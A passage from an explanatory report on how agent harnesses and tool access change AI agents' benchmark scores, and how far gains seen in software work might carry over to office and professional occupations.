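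The gap for a frontier model was even larger on puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it has to discover. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and 99.9% in a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

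The 37-point gap shows that a strong model can still depend heavily on its harness. Long games produce a lot of history, and the outcome may depend on which parts of it the model can still see. Long professional projects might have the same problem, so better context management could help there too. But a puzzle environment responds to every action immediately, and the agent needs no knowledge of a company or its customers, so the result is weak evidence of how much any occupation would gain. OpenAI may also have trained Astra to use these features, so another model might gain less from them.

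### Work that people judge

Two benchmarks use people to grade finished professional work. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compare an agent's work with that of a professional in the same field. Li and colleagues, citing OpenAI, report that the experts rated GPT-5.4's work as equal or better 83.0% of the time, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The Remote Labor Index uses roughly 250 freelance projects, mostly from the marketplace Upwork. When it was released in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, though current agents would probably do better.

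OpenAI's original GDPval paper also tested a small harness change. The team told GPT-5 to check its files for layout errors before submitting them, and its win rate rose by about 5 points. This gain is similar to the gaps between harnesses in the other tests. It also fits the results on financial spreadsheets, where the harness mostly affected how the work was presented, not the numbers.

GPT-5.4 scores 83.0% on GDPval and 38.9 on *JobBench*, but the two scores aren't comparable because GDPval counts experts' preferences and *JobBench* gives points for specific facts and steps. The tasks also differ in an important way. An agent doing a reporter's work on GDPval writes an article from a prepared set of sources. On *JobBench*, it has to use several years of water-quality data and official guidance to work out which communities are at risk.

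In the GDPval version, a person has already chosen much of what the agent sees. In a real office, a person or the harness has to make those choices. Better retrieval could therefore help a lot, but it can only find information that someone has written down.

### Why the gains might carry over

Coding harnesses already work as general office agents. The tests above mostly used existing coding harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex, with a few added tools. A shell and a programming language let a model edit spreadsheets, search PDFs, query databases and convert files. Improvements to context management, retries and stopping rules can therefore apply to many occupations at once.

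Better harnesses may help agents even more in other occupations, because agents fail more of the tasks there. The best models now fail so few tasks on SWE-bench Verified that no harness can raise their scores much, whereas the best agent on Agents' Last Exam fails three quarters of the tasks. Developers have also spent far less time adapting harnesses to tax returns than to bug fixes, so some easy improvements probably remain.

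The largest gain may come from giving the agent access to a company's systems. An agent that can't open the accounting system fails every task that needs it. Connecting the agent could raise the pass rate on those tasks from zero to whatever the model can achieve, with no change to the weights. The office benchmarks don't measure this gain, because they give every harness access from the start.

### Why they might not

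Giving an agent more access can also cause problems. In *EVOHARNESSBENCH*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) took tasks from Agents' Last Exam and from a benchmark of company workflows, and added more tools, written procedures or specialist agents to the harness in stages. Everything the earlier tasks required was still available, but performance on them fell by 12.1% as the number of tools grew, by 13.8% as the number of procedures grew, and by 46.4% when a lead agent had to choose among a growing number of specialists. A large company has many systems, so connecting an agent to all of them could make it worse at work it already did well.

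The lack of verifiers is probably the most serious limit. In one *Harness-Bench* task, agents apply a company policy to a set of cases, including one with a missing receipt. Of the 70 combinations of model and harness, 64 got the main rulings right, but 21 failed to cite an exception that applied to the missing receipt. In software, an omission like this might make a test fail. Here the harness gets no signal that the work is incomplete, so nothing triggers it to continue.

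Across the benchmark, agents scored at least 80% on 55% of the business tasks, compared with 39% of the software tasks. But they completed only about 22% of the business tasks in full, a slightly smaller share than for software. When business work is mostly right, a person may still have to find what is missing, which may take almost as long as doing the task.

Many decisions also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. The shop's accountant may know that one supplier always sends its invoices late, or that the owner treats a certain van as private. Poeltl and colleagues handled part of this problem by giving every agent written house standards. A company can improve its harness the same way, but someone who knows the unwritten rules has to notice them and write them down. Unlike a programmer, that person often can't also build the check that enforces them.

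Liability also limits the gain. An accountant or lawyer who signs a document is responsible for its contents, even if a good agent drafted it. A harness that raises the share of correct returns from 80% to 90% doesn't remove the need to read every return, because the accountant doesn't know which ones are wrong. The accountant can read less only when errors are rare or easy to find. Programmers review code too, but they can often release a change to a few users first and withdraw it if something breaks.

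Because of these limits, the largest gains reported for software probably won't carry over to most professional work. In office work, choosing a better general harness seems likely to add a few points, and a team could gain much more by building a harness for one repetitive, checkable task. For work that mainly requires judgment, the existing tests give little reason to expect much from the harness alone.

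### Which occupations are most like software?

Data analysis is the closest to software development, since much of it is already programming. Bookkeeping, financial modelling and handling clinical-trial data are also close. The work is done in files, an agent can practise on a copy, and many errors show up as totals that don't agree or facts that don't match the source. The main differences from software are private records and the lack of public examples.

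Some engineering design also resembles programming. Engineers who lay out computer chips or plan how a machine will cut a part can test a design in a simulator before anyone builds it, and a harness can run that simulator as it would run a test suite. But the engineering software is often graphical and expensive, and manufacturing mistakes are costly to reverse.

Legal drafting, journalism and policy analysis produce text, as programming does, but they have few automatic tests. A harness can check that a quotation matches its source or that a contract uses its defined terms consistently, but it can't test whether the contract will hold up in court. Teaching, management and sales depend more on other people, so an agent mostly helps with preparation and records. Nursing, construction and repair work have the least in common with programming, apart from their paperwork.

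Agents don't necessarily do well at work that resembles software development. The hardest group in *Agents' Last Exam* includes chip and circuit-board layout, even though software can check both. On *JobBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39.2 on computing and mathematical occupations and 64.2 on the group that includes reporters. The resemblance is relevant to how much a harness could improve an agent's results, but no benchmark has yet measured that improvement separately for each occupation with enough tasks to distinguish between occupations.
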